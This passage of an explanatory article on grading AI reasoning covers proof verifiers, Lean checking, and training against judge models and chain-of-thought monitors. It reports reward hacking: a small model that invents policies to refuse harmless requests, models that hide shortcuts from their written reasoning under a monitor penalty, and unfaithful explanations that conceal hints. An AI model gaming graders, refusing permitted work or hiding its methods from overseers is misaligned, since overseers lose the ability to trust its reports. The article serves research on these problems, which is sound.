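|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Finds no faults | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Complete | Invents a fault | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.76 |
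| Gapped | Identifies the gap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Gapped | Finds no faults | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |

The reward in the third row is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × (1 − 0) × 1 = 0.24. A prover that can't repair a proof gets a higher reward for reporting the gap than for hiding it, but fixing the gap earns four times as much. If the prover can only claim a score of 1 or give itself a 0 and identify a real fault, claiming 1 gives the higher expected reward only when the proof is more likely than not to pass.

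However, the formula rewards agreement with the verifier, which isn't quite the same as honesty. If the verifier overlooks the gap and scores the proof 1, a prover that also finds no faults gets a reward of 1.00, while one that correctly reports the gap and scores itself 0 gets only 0.76.

As the prover improved, its errors became harder for people to find, so the team automated the labelling of new proofs. The verifier reviewed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the reviews that reported faults. A proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed reviews supported, or 1 if no review found a real fault. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human grading entirely. One weakness is that a proof whose flaw the verifier always misses is labelled 1, which trains the verifier to keep missing that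 flaw.

### The competition results

To solve hard problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and reviewed each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs using the reviews, for up to 16 rounds, and stopped early if a proof passed all 64 reviews. Mathematicians graded the final proofs:

| Competition | Result |
|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved, gold-medal level |
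| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another, gold-medal level |
| Putnam 2024 (undergraduate) | 118 of 120 points, against a best human score of 90 |

These grades are much better evidence than the paper's comparison of its prover with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on easier problems, where DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. The prover was trained to get high scores from that verifier, unlike the other two models.

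Every problem the model fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 reviews, and the model usually identified the real flaws in its unsuccessful proofs. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with experts, but they give no figure for that agreement or for how often the verifier's scores match an expert's. The results show that the whole system worked, but not how good the grader was or how much the meta-verifier contributed.

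### Proof graders in 2026

Later studies investigated those questions directly. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs of university-level problems, then asked models to judge each proof without a reference solution. A second model compared the judges' reasons with the experts' notes. The table shows percentages for four of the judges.

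| | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9 | 73.3 | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 35.0 |

Claude Opus 4.8 accepted most of the flawed proofs. GPT-5.5 was stricter, but nearly all of the valid proofs it rejected had only harmless omissions or unusual notation. The gap between the last two columns shows that the judges often reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, which is the problem DeepSeek built its meta-verifier to solve. These figures probably understate what a grader could do at the end of 2026, because newer models have since appeared and the team chose proofs on which an AI verifier had wavered.

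The same study is one of the few to test how much checking the verifier helps. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier in stages and tested it on 94 proofs. Its score is the harmonic mean of the percentage of valid proofs it accepted and the percentage of flawed proofs it rejected.

| Verifier | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts only | 66.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 69.0 |
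| With more expert-annotated proofs | 66.4 |
| With repaired, correct proofs added | 79.1 |
| Accepting a proof only if all eight reviews pass it | 82.1 |

Rewarding sound reasons added 2.6 points, but a gain that small is uncertain with only 94 proofs. Adding correct proofs to unbalanced training data helped far more. The final verifier easily beat GPT-5.5, at 70.6, but its training relied on experts throughout. Even its meta-verifier received the expert's annotation when it graded a review, whereas DeepSeek's meta-verifier had to assess the faults itself.

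Graders do better with a reference solution, which is the nearest thing a proof has to an answer key. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) gave model judges a reference solution and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human graders on 200 olympiad proofs. GPT-OSS-120B, a cheap open model, agreed with the humans on 87.5% of the proofs (a kappa of 0.72) for 32 cents. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 85.5% (0.68) for $32. Failing every proof would have matched the humans 71.5% of the time, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is the more useful figure. On a larger set, humans had failed about one in seven of the proofs that three cheap judges all passed. Grayzel does not claim that the results would hold without a reference solution.

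*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) reports even better agreement. Its judge, which had a reference solution, agreed with IMO medallists on whether a proof solved the problem in 48 of 50 cases and was too strict in the other two. However, the sample contained only proofs that the judge had scored 0, 5, 6 or 7 out of 7, and none that it had scored from 1 to 4.

Exact grades are harder to match. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into correct solutions and had two people grade 48 of the altered solutions from 0 to 7. The graders gave the same score 58% of the time and came within a point 85% of the time. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalizes small differences less than large ones, was 0.76, and none of the 20 models tested did as well.

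Averaging several grades helps, as it does with human raters. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), single grades from a small judge had a correlation of 0.56 with human grades on 90 proofs, while the average of five had a correlation of 0.73. Adding two stronger judges raised the correlation above 0.8. Those judges also used marking schemes based on reference solutions.

By late 2026, automated graders were good enough to train strong provers and do much of the routine marking, but they were still too unreliable to certify an individual difficult proof.

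### What Lean certifies

Formal checking can certify a proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a user or an AI model writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks every inference against basic logical axioms. Lean has had bugs, and according to *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026), language models have exploited bugs in proof checkers to get defective proofs accepted. Checking the proof with independently written versions of the kernel reduces this risk, because they are unlikely to share a bug.

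Lean enforces two of the criteria for reasoning, validity and coherence, almost perfectly, because a proof can't use anything it hasn't established. It would reject the gapped proof that the sum of any two odd numbers is even. But it would accept the same argument if the theorem in the code were only that an odd number added to itself is even. The misread pencil trace has the same fault, because its arithmetic is right but it answers a different question.

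A misstatement can be hard to notice. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. It is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of this statement, but it would accept a correct proof of a misstatement that is true but easier to prove than the intended theorem.

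For advanced mathematics, people may need to check thousands of lines of definitions to know what a formal theorem states. *Magenta* (2026), a system that connects a language model to Lean, uses a judge model to check whether the formal statement matches the question. Lean guarantees that the proof of the formal statement is valid, but the judge model could be wrong about whether that statement matches the question.

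OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows both the value and the limits of such checks. According to Xena, about 45% came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The error broke the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems that did have Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. In one paper, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it covered the conjecture.

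People can also disagree about what the question was. Later that October, OpenAI announced a proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, a set of equations central to particle physics, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists confirmed that the Lean code corresponded to the existence half of a famous prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post, objects that the official problem text excludes this kind of existence proof unless it also establishes further properties. Running the kernel again can't settle this objection, because it concerns what the theorem amounts to rather than any of the inferences.

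Lean doesn't check whether a proof is concise or illuminating either. The extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced in November 2026 by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic with the company's model Claude. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The organisation that develops Lean ran the code and expressed full confidence in it, but no human could read it all. The five physicists likewise wrote that "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof.

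Many of OpenAI's shorter manuscripts also frustrated readers. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Roland Bauerschmidt dismissed some of them as AI garbage and another mathematician couldn't understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems.

Rewarding clarity would therefore need a separate score. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026) ranks models by the quality of their proofs, but found it necessary to filter out incorrect proofs first. The Thinking Reward Model's training data likewise included only traces with correct answers.

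### Using the design outside mathematics

DeepSeek's method depends on shared rules of inference and on experts who can point to the line where an argument fails, and mathematics has plenty of both. Raters of intelligence reports and audio reasoning had neither, and they often disagreed.

*VeriLogic* (2026) trains a model on logic puzzles in ordinary language, which are closely related to mathematics. The model argues for the possible answers and submits formal proofs, which a program checks. The reward also uses the correct answer, and the program doesn't check every sentence of the written reasoning. When the correct answer is "unknown", no proof earns a reward, because failing to prove a statement or its opposite doesn't show that neither follows from the premises.

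The closest counterpart to DeepSeek's meta-verifier outside mathematics is in *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), where a verifier decides whether an image matches a description and explains what is wrong, and a meta-verifier checks whether the fault is real. Training worked substantially better when the verifier marked the fault with a box on the image, and when the verdict and the explanation had separate objectives. A box is easier to check than a paragraph, so part of the lesson may be to ask for objections in a form that someone can test.

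For open-ended requests, *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) expands its verifier's checklist with experience instead of using a second model to test whether the verifier's objections are real. The verifier starts with general criteria, such as whether the content is correct, complete and clear, and whether the text repeats eight-word sequences. It then acquires criteria for particular kinds of task, such as whether a debugging response identifies a specific technical symptom. These additions suggest that general criteria alone weren't enough.

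Nobody seems to have applied DeepSeek's full design to legal argument. Lawyers could grade a set of arguments and then grade a model's criticisms of them, but the second stage would work only where the lawyers agree on what counts as a fault. A meta-verifier could check the complaint that a brief cites an overturned case, but it would have much more trouble with the complaint that the brief reads a statute too broadly, since that may be what the two sides are disputing.

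Medicine has the same divide. There is a definite answer to whether a treatment plan overlooks a penicillin allergy in the patient's notes, but often none to whether an operation is too risky for a frail 85-year-old. A grader trained on one group of doctors' judgments might mark down a plan that another group would recommend.

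## What happens when a model is trained on a grade for its written reasoning

Medicine also has an example of a reasoning grade that is far too easy to earn. In *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, Kansal and Jha (2026) trained two Qwen3 models to answer multiple-choice questions about diagnoses and treatments. Besides checking the answers, they tried several rewards for the written reasoning. One of these, "thinking quality", scored reasoning for being well organized and step-by-step, regardless of the task.

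### Counting "first", "then" and "therefore"

The thinking quality score has three parts:

- 50% for a trace of more than 20 characters
- 30% for the number of words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally"
- 20% for numbered lists

The grade also includes a penalty for repetition. The table shows how three texts would score on the pencil problem, assuming that four different keywords earn full marks for the keyword part.

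| Text | Length | Keywords | List | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blank page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "3 × 8 = 24 pencils bought. 2 × 5 = 10 given away. 24 − 10 = 14." | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "1. First, then. 2. Therefore, finally." | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The last text contains no reasoning at all, yet it scores twice as high as the correct solution.

Kansal and Jha report that this reward made the output more readable at first, but was often unstable and led to reward hacking, producing traces that did little to help the model answer. They trained with groups of two traces, so GRPO's normalization discarded the size of the gap between the rewards. When both answers are right, one extra "therefore" could decide which trace training reinforces.

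The accuracy figures fit this account but don't prove it. The smaller model scored 70.9% after learning from example solutions. Further training with an answer check raised this to 79.5%, but training on a mixture of four rewards, including one for thinking quality, lowered it to 55.2%. The other rewards in the mixture may have caused much of this drop, because training on just two of the others also lowered accuracy, to 68.0%.

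The most successful reward also counted words, but these were medical terms. Kansal and Jha had generated each question from a chain of facts in a medical knowledge graph, a database that records, for example, which drugs treat which diseases. They rewarded the model for mentioning the terms in that chain and penalized wrong answers, which brought accuracy to 82.2%. The chain is a kind of answer key for the reasoning, so this method doesn't help with questions that have no key. The reward could also be exploited. A wrong answer loses 1 point and a right one earns only 0.1, while mentioning every term earns up to 1.5. A wrong answer that mentions every term can therefore score 0.5, five times as much as a right answer that mentions none.

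### Training against a judge model

A judge model that reads the text should be harder to fool than a word counter. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general requests that have no checkable answer. The judges graded finished responses rather than reasoning traces, but the danger is the same because the model can raise its grade without doing better work.

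To detect this, the team used OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as a "gold-standard" judge, which scored responses from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. They then trained three other models for up to 1,200 steps with the small judges' scores as their reward, and used the gold-standard judge to grade the results. If the small judge's scores rise while the gold-standard judge's scores fall, the model is exploiting the small judge.

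Some small judges gave a score immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning. The table compares five of them. Agreement is Krippendorff's alpha between the small judge and the gold-standard judge on responses written before the training.

| Small judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, immediate score | 0.88 | Low |
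| The same, with marking criteria for each request | 0.90 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasons first, no imitation | 0.86 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasons first, learned by imitation | 0.86 | High |
| 8 billion, reasons first, learned by imitation | 0.89 | High |

All five judges agreed well with the gold standard on existing text, but the one that agreed best still failed in training. Models trained with the immediate-score judges came to score close to 9 out of 9 with those judges, but the gold-standard judge rated them poorly. Using a larger judge only delayed this. Agreement with a trusted rater is the usual evidence for a quality score, but here it did not predict which judges were safe to train on.

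The two judges at the bottom of the table only appeared to solve the problem. When Liu and colleagues read the models' outputs, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits. It invented a policy that banned the request, made the response appear to end, and then added a note praising the refusal. All 100 outputs that the team inspected used this strategy. The gold-standard judge gave them high scores, and rewriting its instructions to warn against the trick didn't help.

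The small Llama model also fooled a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred it to Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, which placed it above DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder prompts, but another version, trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses, scored 86.2% on them, almost level with OpenAI's o3.

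The gold-standard judge was a poor check because the small judges had learned its way of reasoning, including its weaknesses. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but judge models share many biases, such as favoring text that sounds plausible. A better judge might detect this trick, and these judges are no longer the best available. The experiment still shows that a weak model can find a flaw in a much stronger judge if it trains for long enough.

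Scores from the gold-standard judge climbed slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply, probably when the models discovered the strategy. The Thinking Reward Model's training runs lasted 300 steps. A run of that length with Liu and colleagues' judges would have ended before the problem appeared.

### Google's accidental penalty

Grading a reasoning trace has another drawback, because developers also read traces to find out what a model is doing. *CoT Monitoring*, an early OpenAI paper on the subject, includes a trace that showed a frontier model was reward hacking while it worked on a code repository. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called this kind of monitoring promising but possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their training decisions affect it.

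In October 2026 Google published some evidence of that fragility. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) accompanied the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the run in question was a small one that belonged to no production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to the written reasoning. (A shortcut here means a way to pass a task's checks without really doing the task.) Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

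- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves became 26% more frequent.
- The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% increase applies directly to shortcuts, it would take 126 by the end. It would mention about 80 of them, down from 89, and leave 46 unmentioned, up from 11.

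For example, suppose a model makes four attempts at a hard programming task. Each attempt earns 1 point for passing the tests and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| Attempt | Reward without penalty | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution, passes | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |
| Real attempt, fails | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.51 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 | +0.58 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
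| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | +0.58 | 1 | +0.90 |

The penalty discourages attempts that mention the shortcut. But training now reinforces an unmentioned shortcut as strongly as a real solution, and more strongly than it did before the penalty. If real solutions are rare, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to take the same shortcut and leave it out of the reasoning. Training reinforces whichever attempts score well, so this can happen without the model planning it.

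Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since models often learn more of them during ordinary training. This was one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

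Google writes in its report, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that "we avoid training directly against our monitors" and that it doesn't use their output as a training signal. It uses what the monitors find to repair the training tasks that allowed shortcuts. This removes the reward for taking a shortcut, whether or not the shortcut appears in the model's written reasoning.

The result may not apply to every quality score, because grading coherence or focus is different from penalizing a model for admitting to a shortcut. But the same thing could happen whenever a grader penalizes something the model can keep doing without mentioning it. For example, a judge that marks down guesses rewards a model for presenting a guess as a deduction.

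### Reasoning that leaves out what mattered

Models leave things out of their reasoning even when they haven't been penalized for including them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested this by adding hints about the answer to test questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often invented arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hint.

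Counting how often written reasoning mentions a hint or shortcut can make the reasoning look less faithful than it is. Exame also reports on a 2026 paper by Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, which found that a hint can influence the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test were faithful by other measures. Google's count of unmentioned shortcuts could have the same flaw, but the increase during training is still informative because the flaw could explain it only by growing during training.

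Some forms of training can also make a model's written reasoning stop matching what it does, even when the reasoning isn't graded. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to take shortcuts. When training included the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, the models still took shortcuts but wrote as if they were really solving the problem. A plausible reason is that the original model would rarely have written about cheating, so the penalty discouraged the trained models from writing about it.

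OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) suggests that this will get harder to avoid. Better pretraining and some architecture changes help a model reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. A model with more control over its written reasoning should also be better at writing what a grader rewards.

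A misleading reasoning trace can do more harm than no trace. Exame describes a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another, GPT-6 Astra, for violations. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The number of records is unknown, nobody has explained the result, and other studies have found that access to reasoning helps monitors. But the result resembles what happened when Tu and colleagues' judges read persuasive reasoning for wrong answers.

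### SAIL-RL and the case for grading reasoning

Leaving the reasoning ungraded causes problems too. In *SAIL-RL*, Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about images. They found that when they rewarded only its answers, those answers followed less and less from its reasoning late in training, which they call "reasoning collapse". *Prioritizing the Best* found the same effect, so it probably isn't limited to one model.

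Their remedy is a thinking reward. A judge model answers yes or no to three questions about each trace: whether the logic is sound, whether the claims fit the image, the question and general knowledge, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. The thinking reward is the share of yeses, and the full reward is:

reward = 0.9 × (thinking decision × thinking reward × answer reward) + 0.1 × format reward

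The thinking decision is 1 if the model chose correctly whether to reason at length, and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the answer reward, as in the Thinking Reward Model's formula, prevents good marks for reasoning from making up for a wrong answer. Shu and colleagues compare this to a logical "and", in which every part has to be correct, though the comparison isn't exact because the thinking reward is an average.

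In the lucky pencil trace, two wrong multiplications cancel out. The trace fails on logic, but its answer follows from its steps. If the judge counts mistakes like "3 × 8 = 26" only as logical errors, the trace gets two yeses out of three and a reward of 0.7. If the judge also counts them as factual errors, the reward is 0.4. The sound trace gets 1.0 and the misread one 0.1, so under GRPO's formula the lucky trace's advantage is +0.27 in the first case, which reinforces it, and −0.27 in the second, which discourages it.

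With the thinking reward, the answers stayed consistent with the reasoning throughout training. This is less impressive than it sounds, since the model was being rewarded for that very score. The decline in the answer-only run is more informative, because nothing in that run targeted consistency. The accuracy results are also independent of the judge's opinion of the reasoning:

| | Answer-based reward | SAIL-RL |
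|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 55.0 | 58.2 |
| LogicVista | 61.4 | 63.8 |
| MathVision | 47.3 | 49.4 |
| DynaMath | 36.7 | 38.3 |

Shu and colleagues credit these gains to the thinking reward, but the right-hand figures are identical to those of the complete system, which also rewards the decision about when to reason, so part of the gain may come from that second reward. The method also beat an answer-based reward on two Qwen models, by 1.7 to 3.1 points.

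Two design choices made at least as much difference as the thinking reward itself. Adding the three main rewards instead of multiplying them lowered results by 2.3 to 3.3 points, which Shu and colleagues attribute to reward hacking, since a model could make up for poor reasoning with a correct answer. Replacing the yes-or-no verdicts with scores between 0 and 1 lowered results by 2.1 to 4.4 points. They suspect that judges can't reliably tell a 0.7 from a 0.8, and that the noise disrupts training. Reweighting the three questions changed results by at most half a point, too little to show that any one matters more.

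A graded trace can therefore improve accuracy and stay consistent with the answer, at least over one training run and when an answer key is available. But a trace can be consistent without being faithful, as when a model takes its answer from a hint and then invents an argument for it. SAIL-RL's judge would pass such a trace on consistency, and might pass it on the other two questions if the argument was good. Multiplying by the answer reward doesn't prevent this when the shortcut leads to the right answer, as shortcuts tend to do. Shu and colleagues didn't test for hidden shortcuts, and Google's report doesn't test a reward like theirs, so the two findings are compatible.

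### Letting a reviewer divide up the reward

*Deliberative Credit Assignment*, a proposal from an AI safety researcher, tries to use a grader without giving the model an incentive to deceive it. Whether a trace earns a reward depends only on the answer check. A separate reviewer model then reads the trace and assigns the reward to the steps that contributed to the solution, so training makes only those steps more likely.

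The proposal rests on two arguments. First, deceiving the reviewer is pointless because it can change which steps are rewarded but not the size of the reward. Second, honest reasoning should prevail over time. When the trace shows how the model reached its answer, the reviewer can reward the right steps, and the model learns faster than it would if a misleading trace led the reviewer to reward the wrong ones.

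One objection is that models would still learn to write reasoning for show. They might add needless checks, or make deliberate mistakes to catch them. The fixed total doesn't rule this out, because training makes particular words more or less likely based on their share of the reward. Suppose a correct solution to the pencil problem ends with "Wait, let me verify that. Yes, 14 is right." If the reviewer gives this line a share of the reward, the model will write such lines more often, even though the trace as a whole gets no extra reward.

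One version of the proposal rewards every word in a useful step and no other words, so a trace with more words in apparently useful steps would receive more total reward. The total is fixed only if the reviewer has a set amount to divide among the steps, and the proposal doesn't explain how that would work.

The argument about honest reasoning has a similar weakness. When a model takes a shortcut and hides it behind a plausible derivation, the reviewer sees only the derivation and will probably reward it. The model then gets better at writing such derivations. This may well be slower than learning from honest traces, but the model doesn't choose the faster option, because training reinforces whatever earned a reward this time.

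*Deliberative Credit Assignment* describes itself as theoretical, with experiments planned, so neither the method's benefits nor the objection has been tested. The method also needs an answer key to set the reward, so at best it would make better use of an existing key.

### Grading only the explanation

Another option is to grade only the explanation that the user sees. The model can then guess, backtrack and mention shortcuts in its reasoning without losing marks, and monitors can still read that reasoning. The run in which Google's grader couldn't see the reasoning is a small test of this, and mentions of shortcuts held steady.

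That run leaves open whether pressure on the visible explanation can affect the hidden reasoning. The same model writes both, so a habit it learns in one could spread to the other. Mowshowitz names this indirect pressure as one possible reason reasoning is getting harder to monitor. A fuller test would train one model with a grade for its reasoning and another with the same grade for its explanation, then compare how often each hides a shortcut.

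Grading the explanation doesn't prevent reward hacking either. Liu and colleagues graded only the visible response, and their models learned to write fake refusals. Those models didn't write separate reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether ungraded reasoning would have revealed the strategy.

The larger problem is that the grade no longer measures the reasoning that produced the answer. A model could reach 14 using the lucky trace's bad arithmetic, then write a clean explanation with 24 and 10 in the right places. The user would get a correct argument, which is often all they need, but the model would earn full marks despite using a method that fails on the next problem.

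### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Some grades might make reasoning more revealing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a trace for how much it reveals about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which for a given question is:

information = uncertainty about the output without the trace − uncertainty about the output with the trace

If an observer who knows only the pencil problem thinks the model is equally likely to answer 14 or 19, the observer's uncertainty is 1 bit. A trace that makes the model's answer certain supplies 1 bit of information. This calculation uses no answer key and no monitor whose preferences the model could learn to satisfy.

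Bakker and Anwar tested this training on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. The training made all three easier to monitor. In models without this problem, it also made unsafe responses easier to predict from the reasoning.

This is direct evidence that training on the reasoning doesn't always make it less revealing, since the effect depends on what the grade rewards, and that some of the damage from training against a monitor can be repaired. But like ReCEval's information gain, the measure scores a trace as highly for pointing to a wrong answer as for pointing to a right one.
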